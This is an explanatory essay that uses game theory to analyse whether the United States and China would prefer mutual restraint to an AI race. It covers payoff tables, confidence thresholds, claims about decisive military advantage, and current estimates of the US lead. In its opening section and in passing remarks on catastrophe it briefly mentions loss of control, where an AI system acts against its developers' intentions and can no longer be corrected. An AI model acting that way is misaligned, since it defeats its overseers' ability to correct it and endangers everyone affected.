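# Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma: when states prefer mutual restraint to an AI race

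## The two games and the payoffs that separate them

In an AI race, states compete to be first to build artificial intelligence strong enough to shift the balance of power between them. The competitors are usually the United States and China. Writers describe the goal as either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists what the first state to build AGI might gain: new markets, influence over technical standards, geopolitical leverage and military strength. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a stronger assumption, that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage, meaning that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones,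 could no longer deter the state that holds it. Both works also warn that the rivalry could end in war between great powers or in loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard models of whether two governments in an AI race could agree to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing, whatever its rival does, so any agreement has to overcome a constant incentive to break it. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does, and the obstacle is doubt that the other will.

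### One choice, four outcomes

In the simplest version, two states, A and B, each make a single choice without seeing the other's. They can choose restraint, which means holding back dangerous AI development, or racing, which means continuing it. Each state assigns a number, its payoff, to each of the four possible outcomes, and game theorists use standard letters for these payoffs. T (temptation) is what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. R (reward) is what it gets from mutual restraint, and P (punishment) is what it gets from mutual racing. S (the sucker's payoff) is what it gets by holding back while its rival races.

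A payoff covers everything the government cares about, safety as well as money and power, so it already includes any fear of losing control of an AI system. Only the order of the four payoffs determines which kind of game it is. The model also treats a state as one chooser with one set of preferences, which greatly simplifies any real government.

Take T = 12, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

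| Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 for holding back too and 12 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best whatever the other side does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. A state that stopped racing while its rival continued would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could go from 10 to 12 by racing while the other held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player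 needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work, so a government that is sure of those doesn't need to guess what its rival wants or expects.

The prisoner's dilemma was played before it had that name. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row to see whether real players would reach the Nash equilibrium, and they did not. John Nash replied, in comments that Flood printed in his 1952 report, that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, so the experiment left open what it would be rational to do in just one. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Tucker titled his May 1950 handout "A Two-Person Dilemma"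 (Rasmusen 2005), and the name "prisoner's dilemma", which is often credited to him, first appeared in print in 1957.

Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but racing alone is worth 2 to a state instead of 12. This could be because a state that rushed ahead would run a high risk of losing control of what it built, or of provoking an attack before it finished.

| Trust dilemma (R > T, R > P, P > S) | B holds back | B races |
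|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 10 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because it gets 1 rather than 0. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states are better off under mutual restraint. R, P and S are the same in both games, which differ only in whether T is larger or smaller than R, that is, whether a state certain of its rival's restraint would race.

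The trust dilemma's other name, the stag hunt, comes from a few lines in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters are after a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post, but a hare runs past one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it. Skyrms (2001) observes in *The Stag Hunt* that the story leaves out details a game theorist would need, such as how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and how likely the hunt is to succeed. Later readers drew contrary lessons from the story, and the game allows for both because it has two equilibria. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, used it in 1959 to illustrate why states fail to realise shared interests. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that Rousseau had been illustrating how early people could cooperate, at least for as long as a common need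 lasted.

### Two games without a dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma both assume that states would gain from mutual restraint but will not achieve it automatically. Oye, writing about arms and trade, describes what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

| Deadlock (T > P > R > S) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 10, 10 |

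In deadlock, racing is the dominant strategy, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but both sides also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Two governments that saw great benefits in fast AI progress and little danger would be in this position. No treaty could give them an outcome they both prefer to the race. Oye's example is a Soviet Union and a United States that both prefer arms racing to arms control.

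| Harmony (R > T and S > P) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 2, 1 |
| A races | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In harmony restraint is dominant. A government might reach this point if it believed that joining a race would only add to a danger its rival had already created. Oye's example is the economist who thinks open trade the best policy for a country even when every other country closes its borders. Such a state needs no agreement, because it would hold back without one. (The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman print for their trust dilemma have this order, apparently by a slip, since their text describes a trust dilemma.)

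In the remaining combination, T exceeds R and S exceeds P, so each state wants to race only if the other gives way. This game is called Chicken, after two drivers who head straight for each other and wait to see who will swerve. Because a reputation for recklessness is an advantage in Chicken, the game calls for different tactics from the two main games.

Oye cites a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner. An analyst who observes conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the states failed to achieve a common interest, and one who observes cooperation should consider harmony before crediting the states with resisting temptation. The warning applies to AI because a race looks the same whether the two states are in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma, or a trust dilemma where neither believes the other would stop. Abraham and colleagues calculate the payoffs from the prize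 for arriving first and the risks of haste, and they get a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depending on how large they assume each to be.

Officials can also lose sight of the question by leaving out an outcome. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered three possibilities. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly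 biased the analysis. Nicholson had estimated T, P and S but not R, and without R nobody can tell whether Britain would have been tempted to build if Russia held back. An argument for racing to AGI that compares only winning, losing and a tie omits the same outcome, in which neither side races.

### How sure a state must be

In a prisoner's dilemma a state's opinion of its rival makes no difference to what it should do. In a trust dilemma that opinion settles the matter, and a short calculation gives the point at which it does. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. If A holds back, its average payoff is

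q × R + (1 − q) × S

and if A races, its average payoff is

q × T + (1 − q) × P.

Restraint is the better choice when

q × (R − T) > (1 − q) × (P − S).

On the left is what A gains by holding back if B does the same, multiplied by the chance that B does. On the right is what A loses by holding back if B races, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for q gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint is the better choice:

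required confidence = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, this comes to 1 / (8 + 1), or 1/9, about 11 per cent. At that probability, both choices have an average payoff of 10/9. At any higher probability restraint does better, so a state with these payoffs should hold back even when it thinks its rival will probably race.

This figure is surprisingly low, in large part because of the value chosen for S. In the example, a state that holds back alone gets 0, barely worse than the 1 it would get from mutual racing. Someone who expects the loser of an AI race to lose its independence would set S far lower. The table shows how the required confidence shifts when one or two payoffs change.

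| Case | R | T | P | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Falling behind is worse | 10 | 2 | 1 | −7 | 50% |
| Falling behind is ruinous | 10 | 2 | 1 | −71 | 90% |
| Racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Racing alone is better still | 10 | 9.9 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| Any race is a disaster, joined or not | 10 | 2 | −49 | −50 | 11% |

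As T rises towards R, the required confidence approaches 100 per cent. Once T exceeds R, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. As S rises to meet P, the required confidence falls to zero and the game becomes harmony. A trust dilemma with T just below R is therefore nearly as hard to manage as a prisoner's dilemma, even though the definitions separate the two games sharply at T = R. Proving that R exceeds T does not by itself show that an agreement is within reach.

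Katzke and Futerman argue that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so the extreme dangers of an ASI race make even imperfect checking good enough. This is right if T and S stay fixed, but the formula does not include the gap between R and P. In the bottom row, that gap has grown from 9 to 59, yet the required confidence is still 1/9. A state that sat out the race would suffer the disaster too, so S has fallen along with P. Greater danger lowers the required confidence only if it makes racing less attractive relative to holding back.

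### How two states that prefer restraint can end up racing

In every row of that table, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, but in several rows aiming for it is also the riskier choice. The stag hunt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this. Each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The required confidence that the other will hunt stag is therefore 3/4. If each hunter thinks the other is only 70 per cent likely to do so, both should hunt hare, and each gets 3 instead of 4 even though neither wanted to cheat the other.

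One proposal for a player who has no idea how likely the other is to cooperate is to treat both possibilities as equally likely. Under that rule, a state should race whenever T + P is greater than R + S, or equivalently, whenever the required confidence is above one half. Game theorists then call racing the risk-dominant equilibrium. Hare-hunting is risk-dominant, since 3 + 3 exceeds 4 + 0. Racing in the worked AI example is not, since 2 + 1 is well below 10 + 0, so restraint is both the better outcome and the safer choice. If S is −71 instead, racing becomes risk-dominant, even though mutual restraint still gives each side 10.

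Maximin, a more cautious rule, is to pick the choice whose worst possible result is least bad. It leads to racing in every trust dilemma because S is always the lowest payoff. The Encyclopedia entry includes a good objection, which is that the rule makes sense against an opponent who profits from one's losses, but the other player in a stag hunt may be happy to see one do well. Still, a defence ministry whose job is to plan for the worst may well reason this way.

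Jervis suggests that a hunter might expect another to abandon his own first choice because the other might not understand the situation, might fail to control himself at the sight of a rabbit, or might doubt a third member of the party. Voicing this suspicion gives the others more reason to expect desertion, and so more reason to desert. A may also be sure of B's wishes but unsure whether B is sure of A's. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) distinguishes three sources of trouble. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception comes from an imperfect view of its actions, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about beliefs, including the adversary's beliefs about oneself. Any of them can push q below the required level without changing the payoffs.

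Relations between states add difficulties that Rousseau's hunters did not have. A government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors, so even a well-founded belief in its good intentions can become outdated. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, and other countries had to reckon with that whatever Britain intended. Jervis adds that the dilemma is worst for governments that do not know it exists. He quotes Dean Acheson, then the American secretary of state, telling senators in 1949 that only a country planning aggression could have reason to fear the new NATO treaty. A government that reasons like this will take the other side's alarm as proof of hostile intent and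 arm further, so two states that both want peace can end up in an arms race.

In Jervis's account, this process depends most on how much a state loses by being exploited, which is P − S in the formula. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about S, and much of the disagreement about AI has the same form, with a decisive military advantage in place of the bomb.

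A state can also be wrong to read its rival sympathetically. Jervis gives the example of British policy towards Hitler, which treated an aggressor as an insecure power with limited grievances. A state that diagnoses a trust dilemma is claiming that both it and its rival prefer mutual restraint (R) to racing while the other holds back (T). If the rival actually prefers T, the state that restrains itself gets S, the payoff for holding back while the other races.

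### What each game demands of an agreement

Reassurance doesn't help in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knows its rival will hold back gets its highest payoff by racing. The payoffs have to change, and Oye lists ways in which states have changed them. A government can buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces both what it could gain from a surprise attack and what its adversary has to fear from one. It can also publicise an agreement, so that breaking it has worse consequences. Suppose, in the first table above, that a penalty takes 3 from the payoff of any state that races while the other holds back. T drops from 12 to 9, below R, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma with a required confidence of 50 per cent. If the penalty applies to racing in all circumstances, P also drops, from 1 to −2, which is below S, and restraint becomes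 dominant. No authority stands above the states to impose such a penalty, but the prospect of retaliation can partly serve as one where the same two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly.

In a trust dilemma, the states need assurance, but the payoffs can stay as they are. Verification supplies some of that assurance. Katzke and Futerman note that it leaves the payoffs unchanged and works by letting each state check that the other is keeping to an agreement. Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other complies and loses little if it doesn't. He also describes a less obvious remedy, making the rival safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both gain if the Soviets protected their missiles better, because a state that can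 survive being cheated has less reason to move first.

Pressure can do harm in this game, because a rival that already wants to hold back and is racing only out of fear may take threats as evidence that the fear was justified. Jervis warns that coercion tends to convince the other side that it faces an aggressor. This lowers that side's estimate of q, the only value that an agreement between two such states needs to raise.

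## The case that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does

The argument for racing assumes that the first state to build AGI or ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, that no government can check or enforce a rival's promise to hold back, and that a state that stopped alone would be at the mercy of one that carried on. If so, racing is the dominant strategy. A state should race against a rival that holds back, because it would win (T exceeds R), and against a rival that races, because otherwise it would lose (P exceeds S). Under the second assumption, the usual solution of an agreement with penalties would fail because nobody could detect cheating and punish it.

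### Aschenbrenner's argument and the official calls to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A state with superintelligence, he writes, would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares its advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well entrenched and about as large as the coalition's, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

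Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find that country's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one.

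Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because a state that cheated would have so much to gain. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building some more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, since a state that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI would be unstable in the same way. He adds that two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain from it.

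Aschenbrenner's alternative is for the United States and its allies to build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. They could pause that long with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. But if superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, China would have no means of holding the winner to that promise, so the difficulty he sees in a treaty between equals would be worse in this deal.

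US government bodies have adopted the goal of winning the AI race. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This was one of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, a defence procurement label that would give the project's supplies national priority. The report described the US and China as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative"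 for the country and its allies. The paper also notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states.

Critics of an all-out race also attribute it to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*).

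### Three claims about the payoffs

A call to win the race can rest on any of three claims, which have different implications for diplomacy. One is that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. That can be true whether or not both states would be better off if both stopped.

Another claim is that both states would be better off with mutual restraint but cannot achieve it. This can be true in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, so anyone who makes the claim must still explain what prevents restraint. Aschenbrenner cites both the incentive to break out of an agreement and the fear that others will act on that incentive. If states have the fear but not the incentive, good verification could be enough to make restraint possible.

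The last claim is that winning is better than mutual restraint, which on its own means only that T exceeds R. It leads to deadlock when a state also expects to win a race that both sides enter. Suppose a government values victory at 10, defeat at 0 and mutual restraint at 6. If it thinks its chance of victory is 50 per cent, mutual racing is worth 5 to it and it would prefer a mutual halt. If it thinks its chance is 70 per cent, mutual racing is worth 7 and it would prefer to race. Both rivals can believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

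A lead therefore makes racing more attractive to the state that has it, but it also makes stopping safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the gap between a front-runner and a laggard because a front-runner can pause while it is ahead, whereas a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Sarah Kreps makes an argument for speed that doesn't depend on winning the race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each state is guessing at what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. If she is right, the payoff from mutual racing (P) is higher than it looks, which moves the game towards deadlock. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection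 that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

### When each state measures itself against the other

Even a state that doesn't want to dominate others can care about its relative strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the usual reasoning. No higher authority exists to protect states, threats can appear without warning, and help from others is uncertain, so each state tries to preserve its power relative to the rest.

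Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this into a formula. Each state tries to maximise

its own AI capability − ψ × its rival's AI capability,

where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a positive number that measures rivalry. They also assume that work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses for safety then loses ground to a rival that doesn't, so each does as little alignment work as it can get away with. They call this a prisoner's dilemma.

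To check that label, suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 4 if it holds back.

| Rivalry (ψ) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | −1 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 | Racing is dominant, but mutual racing and mutual restraint are worth the same |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | −10 | −16 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In every row, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. A state's choice does not change its rival's capability, so the ψ term subtracts the same amount whether the state races or holds back, and racing always adds 6. Concern for relative position tempts a state to race even if it already has all the AI it could use at home, because more would still improve its standing against its rival, whether the rival is ahead, behind or standing still.

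The value of ψ also determines whether the two states have a common interest in stopping. When both race, each gains 6 from its own progress and loses 6 × ψ from the other's. Mutual restraint is better only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state loses more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own. Catalini and colleagues require only that ψ be above 0. Between 0 and 1, their formula gives a deadlock, in which both states prefer a race to mutual restraint. They do think a race would do great harm, but through misaligned AI, which the formula leaves out.

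### Adding a catastrophe that strikes both

Suppose now that ψ is 1 and that racing exposes both states to the same risk of catastrophe, whether one state races or both do. Each state's expected loss, C, is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do to that state. With the numbers above, R is 0, T is 6 − C, P is −C and S is −6 − C.

If the rival is racing, a state gets −C by racing and −6 − C by holding back. It loses C either way, so racing is better by 6 however terrible the catastrophe. If the rival is holding back, the state gets 6 − C by racing and 0 by holding back, so it loses C only if it races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 6 and a trust dilemma if C is above 6. In a trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice if the state's confidence that its rival will also hold back is above 6/C, which is 75 per cent if C is 8 and 10 per cent if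 C is 60.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that a state holding back alone does nothing to reduce the danger. If each state's racing adds to the risk, a state that drops out makes itself safer even while its rival continues. If each state added enough risk, the game would become harmony, in which holding back is each state's best choice whatever its rival does.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory on the case where the rival is already racing. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so takes the prize, V. With probability π (here a probability, not the number 3.14) the system is safe. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. Deployment costs I. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

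first to deploy: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: −(1 − π) × D.

A state prefers being first to being second whenever π × V is greater than I. The catastrophe term drops out of this comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. If I is 1 and π is one half, a state will deploy for any prize worth more than 2. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize also covers the expected catastrophe. The prize must then be worth more than 12 if D is 10, and more than 102 if D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two limits the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects a net loss. A larger catastrophe widens this region without making either state more reluctant to go first.

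Nuclear deterrence differs in his account because a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. Waiting in an AI race gives no such protection, because a rival's misaligned system would harm everyone. The Lowy Institute has published a plain version of the argument. Nobody would sell a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but in a winner-takes-all contest, both governments may know that the technology is unsafe and still be more afraid of the other getting it first.

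Tan's proof compares being first with being second and leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. In the example with D at 10, suppose the prize is 8. The first to deploy can expect −2 (T) and the second −5 (S), so against a racing rival it makes sense to go first. If neither deploys, both get 0 (R), which is better than −2. If both race and each has an even chance of being first, the average is −3.5 (P). These payoffs form a trust dilemma with a required confidence of 43 per cent. The same holds throughout the suicide region, because a prize in that region is by definition too small to justify deploying against a rival that would wait. Tan acknowledges the difference in scope, contrasting his model, which takes the rival's acceleration as given, with the one by Abraham and colleagues, in which states choose before the race begins. His result is a good reason for a state not to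 drop out of a race alone, but it doesn't show that a state would race if it expected its rival to stop.

The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys first. If each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, the risk of catastrophe gives both a reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of building a safe system. For a government that puts its own chance at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent, the premium is 1 when D is 10 and 10 when D is 100. So the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest motive to build it first, if they trust themselves more than their rival. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If both states hold such beliefs, T can exceed R only if the premium applies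 even when the rival holds back, which would mean that a state doubts the rival's restraint will last.

### Would the first developer gain a decisive advantage?

All these models take the prize as given. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question it, and they show how much depends on it by changing a payoff table one number at a time. They begin with the racing side's view, a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They first lower P to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, which leaves racing dominant. They then lower T from 4 to 3, arguing that the first state to develop AGI might not be able to dominate the others.

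They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. T now equals R, so even a state certain of its rival's restraint gains nothing by holding back, and racing is still better against a rival that races. They warn readers not to make much of the exact numbers, and they note that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance. Their argument also supports raising S when T is lowered, which they did not do, because a state that holds back alone is less exposed if the winner cannot dominate it. With T at 2.5 and S at 0.5, the game becomes a trust dilemma with a required confidence of 50 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for this with a "safe loss", in which a state loses the race but stays secure and may share in the benefits.

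The main reason for doubt is that military dominance may require a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 even if a one-level lead is never enough. They give several reasons why long leads may be hard to get. Returns to extra computing power and data diminish, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or steal the leader's model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, in which only the top level withstands the most determined attacks by capable states. A rival that was still far behind could also turn to sabotage.

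Even a state with a large lead in AI would have to turn it into a lead in weapons, and states have been slow to do this with earlier technologies. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that armed forces adopted in many separate applications over several decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The countries that gained most from electricity had strong civilian electrical industries. Russia lacked a strong one, although its navy had submarines comparable to the best foreign ones. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army lacked the equipment and training to encrypt its messages, and German forces learned its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. If AI follows the same timetable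 as electricity, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s.

This makes a sudden victory less likely, but it doesn't make falling behind safe. Ding and Dafoe reject the common view that technological laggards inevitably catch up, and they expect the advantage to go to countries with a broad industrial base in AI. This favours spreading AI through the economy more than reaching AGI a few months early. They acknowledge that one historical case supports only limited conclusions. Proponents of racing also object that much of the delay with electricity came from the time people needed to learn new skills and reorganise their work, and that superintelligent systems might do much of this themselves. Aschenbrenner expects them to solve robotics as well and so automate production. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes sceptics who reply that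 brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker would have to destroy or block practically every weapon in an operation it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence may find methods nobody has thought of. That is possible, but a government that relied on an untested method would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

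Even if Fearon is right that the prize is smaller than the racing side believes, governments might still act as if it were decisive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and a mistaken belief could be enough to make racing look dominant. He and Frelinger have since proposed that the United States prepare to "ride out" the arrival of AGI by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to AI-enabled weapons. These measures would raise S, the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival races, and so make restraint more appealing.

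### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. By that measure, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The top American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But a small percentage lead can still mean a lag of several months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress is about 8 points, or only around 5 per cent of a score of 150. It is also hard to tell from the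 percentages what the better model can do that the other cannot.

Developers' own figures also need to be read with caution. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi-K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 tests Moonshot published, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Although Moonshot chose the tests, the results suggest that a follower can overtake some of the leader's products while still behind the best of them.

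The United States leads China by much less in AI models than in resources. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. The paper concludes that proponents of the race are wrong to assume a durable lead, mainly because of gains in efficiency. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running AI models fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the use of models, and a country that wants to lead must also pay to develop the next one.

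Distillation helps explain how a follower with fewer chips can stay close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite accusations that a competitor distilled another company's model through ordinary paid access, which requires no break-in. It is hard to tell from the size of the gap how much of China's progress comes from distillation, since domestic research would narrow the gap too. For the argument about decisive advantage, the cause of the narrow gap matters less than its size. A tenfold advantage in computing has kept the United States ahead for years, but usually by well under a year.

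Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could give a state a military advantage as decisive as the coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War. The present gap between the two countries is shorter than that, and his claim that a lead of months could be enough relies on an intelligence explosion. Whether the present gap could give the leader a decisive advantage therefore depends on how fast AI can improve itself.

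### The reply from rapid self-improvement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a simple model of a lead. The follower makes its own progress, and knowledge spreading from the leader also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If the leader's own work advances 0.8 points a month faster than the follower's, and the spread of knowledge closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap will settle at 8 points, where the two effects balance. It won't grow further unless the leader speeds up relative to the follower, and it will shrink to nothing if the leader stops.

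An intelligence explosion could supply that extra speed. If better AI makes AI research faster, the leading state speeds up first. If its monthly advantage rose from 0.8 points to 8, the gap in this example would grow toward 80 points instead of 8. The follower might still reach each level only a few months after the leader, but AI would improve far more in each of those months. A mild version of this may already be happening. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of 8 points. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, 8 points of progress would have taken about seven months. Averages over such a short period are rough, but they show how a follower can reduce its lag in months without narrowing the gap in ability.

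Military progress would have to be very fast for the present lead to be decisive. At ten times the normal pace, or a century of progress in a decade, a seven-month lead equals about six years of normal progress. For the lead to match the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in the Gulf War, progress would have to run at 34 to 51 times the normal pace, and factories would have to keep up with the research. Aschenbrenner argues that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, before any large-scale production, if they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them. The leader would then have a few months to act before its rival had similar systems. This argument depends on software alone being able to disable a nuclear power, which Fearon doubts.

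Such a lead is also easy to lose. Aschenbrenner himself says that someone could convey the key algorithms in a one-hour call, and that without much better security China could steal them, or steal a finished automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. Racing without that security would speed up both countries. The present lead would also leave little room for the caution he recommends, since a six-month pause would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead and exceed a four-month one.

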